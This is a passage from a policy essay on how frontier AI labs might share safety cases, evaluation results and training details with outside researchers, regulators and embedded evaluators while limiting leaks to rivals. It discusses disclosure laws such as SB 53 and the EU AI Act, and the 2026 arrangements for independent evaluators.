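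He proposes that labs share far less than their code or weights. Once its models reached an agreed score, a lab would publish its best internal results. It would also publish a safety case, which explains why the lab believes it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticize the safety case openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the lab was still using internally. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment.

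The last proposal could expose the lab to distillation. Epoch AI estimated about 4 billion tokens for distilling DeepSeek's R1, and 10,000 researchers would reach that total if each received 400,000 tokens. Monitoring would help, but giving a smaller group access under stricter limits might provide most of the benefit at less risk. Publishing scores and a safety case would be much less risky, as long as the safety case didn't explain how the lab had trained the model.

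### Can labs share safety methods without helping rivals?

Safety can be hard to separate from capability. RLHF, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A lab that published RLHF purely for safety reasons would still have helped its rivals build a much better product.

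Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains that this overlap is common because research that makes AI safer often makes it more reliable too. She sorts the information that the British and American government AI institutes hold by how risky it would be to share with their counterparts abroad.

Evaluation standards are among the safest items on her list to share. They specify which models to test and how, and a rival that adopted them would learn almost nothing about training a stronger model. The same is true of an agreed definition of an AI incident and software for running tests, such as the UK institute's Inspect platform.

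Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because criminals could also use the techniques that draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Even test results can help a rival by revealing which lines of research are promising. She would keep algorithmic secrets and results from unreleased models out of a broad international network, though a government might still share them with a trusted ally.

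*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes computer security's long-standing view that nobody should rely mainly on hiding how a system works. Hiding it can make an attack harder, but it also keeps honest researchers from finding flaws. Coordinated disclosure lets the field share sensitive findings gradually. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it once the developer has had time to fix it.

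This would work well for a flaw in a safety method that several labs use. It would work less well for a training insight, because there is nothing to fix and the insight still helps rivals once it is published. But if rivals would discover a method independently within about six months, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3, a lab that waited six months to publish it would give away little.

### Overseers can leak too

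Regulators, evaluators, and a lab's partners in an agreement to slow down can't check the lab's claims without access. But everyone who gets access is another possible source of leaks. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

Suppose 100 employees know a training recipe and 100 evaluators and officials learn it too. At Dean's rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one person is a spy rises from 39% to 63%. But if only ten of the outsiders need the recipe, and the rest work from test results and safety records, the chance rises only to 42%.

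Overseers could also lose their access after a leak, because labs share much of this information voluntarily. Thurnherr warns that labs might stop sharing it if a government institute mishandled it.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. A lab that saw the test questions in advance could train its model to pass, so an evaluator may want to run its tests without showing them to the lab. The lab may also not want to hand over its model.

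Partners in an agreement to slow down could check some things without seeing any algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inspectors can detect and count large numbers of chips. They also warn that such monitoring could leak commercial and strategic information, and they recommend technology that reveals as little as possible.

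But a limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the largest run allowed under a fixed limit would, after two years, achieve as much as a run nine times its size does today. At 10x a year, it would match a run 100 times its size. Inspectors would need some idea of how efficient each lab's methods had become, which is close to what labs most want to hide. They could infer part of it by testing the finished models.

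The US government has reasons to want both secrecy and access. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* argues that the government can protect AI companies' trade secrets while monitoring what they are building. Anthropic (2023) suggested that developers record each large training run in a confidential government registry before it begins, including the model's specifications, planned completion date and safety plans. This would give officials early warning, but a single database of every lab's plans would also be an obvious target for spies.

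### What disclosure laws protect

Laws that require frontier labs to disclose safety information generally let them withhold trade secrets from the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also allows developers to redact trade secrets.

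Shlegeris notes that SB 53 also requires companies to report to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The state doesn't have to release these reports in response to public records requests, so the public may never see them.

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documentation of how it trained the model, but they must keep any trade secrets confidential. The public gets only a summary of the training data. The accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access to the riskiest models, but it doesn't explain what counts as appropriate.

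The lab usually makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, and it may be tempted to include information that is merely embarrassing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that authorities shouldn't take such claims at face value. It proposes that they first require information that reveals no secrets, such as error rates, and ask for more if that information looks suspicious. The proposal is for algorithms that make decisions about people, but it could work for frontier labs. For example, a lab could report that its monitoring system had missed 30 of 1,000 planted violations, without explaining how the system works.

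Amodei has said that the state laws Anthropic supported, including SB 53 and RAISE, are no longer enough. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Under his proposal, a government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have much less power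 than the companies they assess.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators are meant to see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's team began working this way in October.

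Labs worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion: having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and banning anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The ban would prevent direct sharing, but evaluators could still remember what they had learned when they later moved to another lab. The ban would also make it harder for the same person to compare two labs' safety practices.

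The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about who decides what to publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. It does redact confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

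Disclosing that a redaction exists is useful but limited. If a report says that a lab removed two pages about how it trained a model to behave safely, readers can't tell whether the pages contained a trade secret or described a serious weakness. A second evaluator who could see the full text and publish a judgment on each redaction would help.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

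Strict secrecy rules can also discourage employees from talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who depend on staff to tell them where to look could miss a problem even if they had access to every document.

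Money could affect their independence too. Anthropic is paying for its first embedded evaluation, by the consulting company Accenture, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

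### Which kind of sharing is best?

The table compares four policies a leading lab could follow.

| Policy | What rivals gain | What the public gains | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including training methods | Every method they have the compute to use | Full scrutiny, but more developers able to build dangerous models | Keeps its lead in compute but loses its lead in methods, so pausing is harder |
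| Share only safety methods | Little from test standards, much more from methods like RLHF | Safer models from several labs, but no warning of hidden ones | Gives up a little of its lead and still has reason to invest |
| Tell the government in confidence | Nothing, unless officials leak | Protection only if officials understand the risk and act | Keeps its lead but risks being stopped, so it may disclose as little as possible |
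| Tell nobody | Only what they can steal or work out | No warning and no independent checks | Has the strongest reason to invest and the most room to pause, but nobody can make it pause |

If labs published everything, the leading lab would still have some reason to do research. Bostrom notes that rivals need time to copy a published idea and that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Publishing everything would also make it harder for one small group to monopolize AI. But once everyone had the algorithms, compute would matter more, so power would tend to go to those who were already wealthy. And if many labs built on the same code, their AIs might all have the same flaw.

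Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept these risks, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and Bostrom thinks openness could bring life-saving AI sooner. He expects the speedup to be modest, though, and for anyone who gives equal weight to future generations, the loss of time for safety work probably matters more.

Telling only the government protects secrets well but does little to prevent an abuse of power. Kokotajlo argues that even company leaders with bad intentions would want to inform the White House, because a president who was already involved would probably treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Reporting to a legislature or several independent agencies would guard better against abuse, but more people could leak the reports.

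Combining these policies looks better than choosing any one of them. A lab could publish what its internal models can do, its safety case and most of its safety methods, while showing training details only to evaluators and officials who need them. Rivals would learn how far ahead the leader was, which might make them hurry, but they would learn few of its training methods. These risks seem worth taking to let outsiders prepare for new capabilities and challenge the lab's judgment.

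Bostrom suggested that openness has little downside while powerful AI is still far off, since early ideas will have spread by the time they matter. He also suggested that a lab could start open and become secretive later. But a lab that can become secretive whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits of AI. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when Bostrom wrote this, yet the company later kept GPT-4's methods secret.
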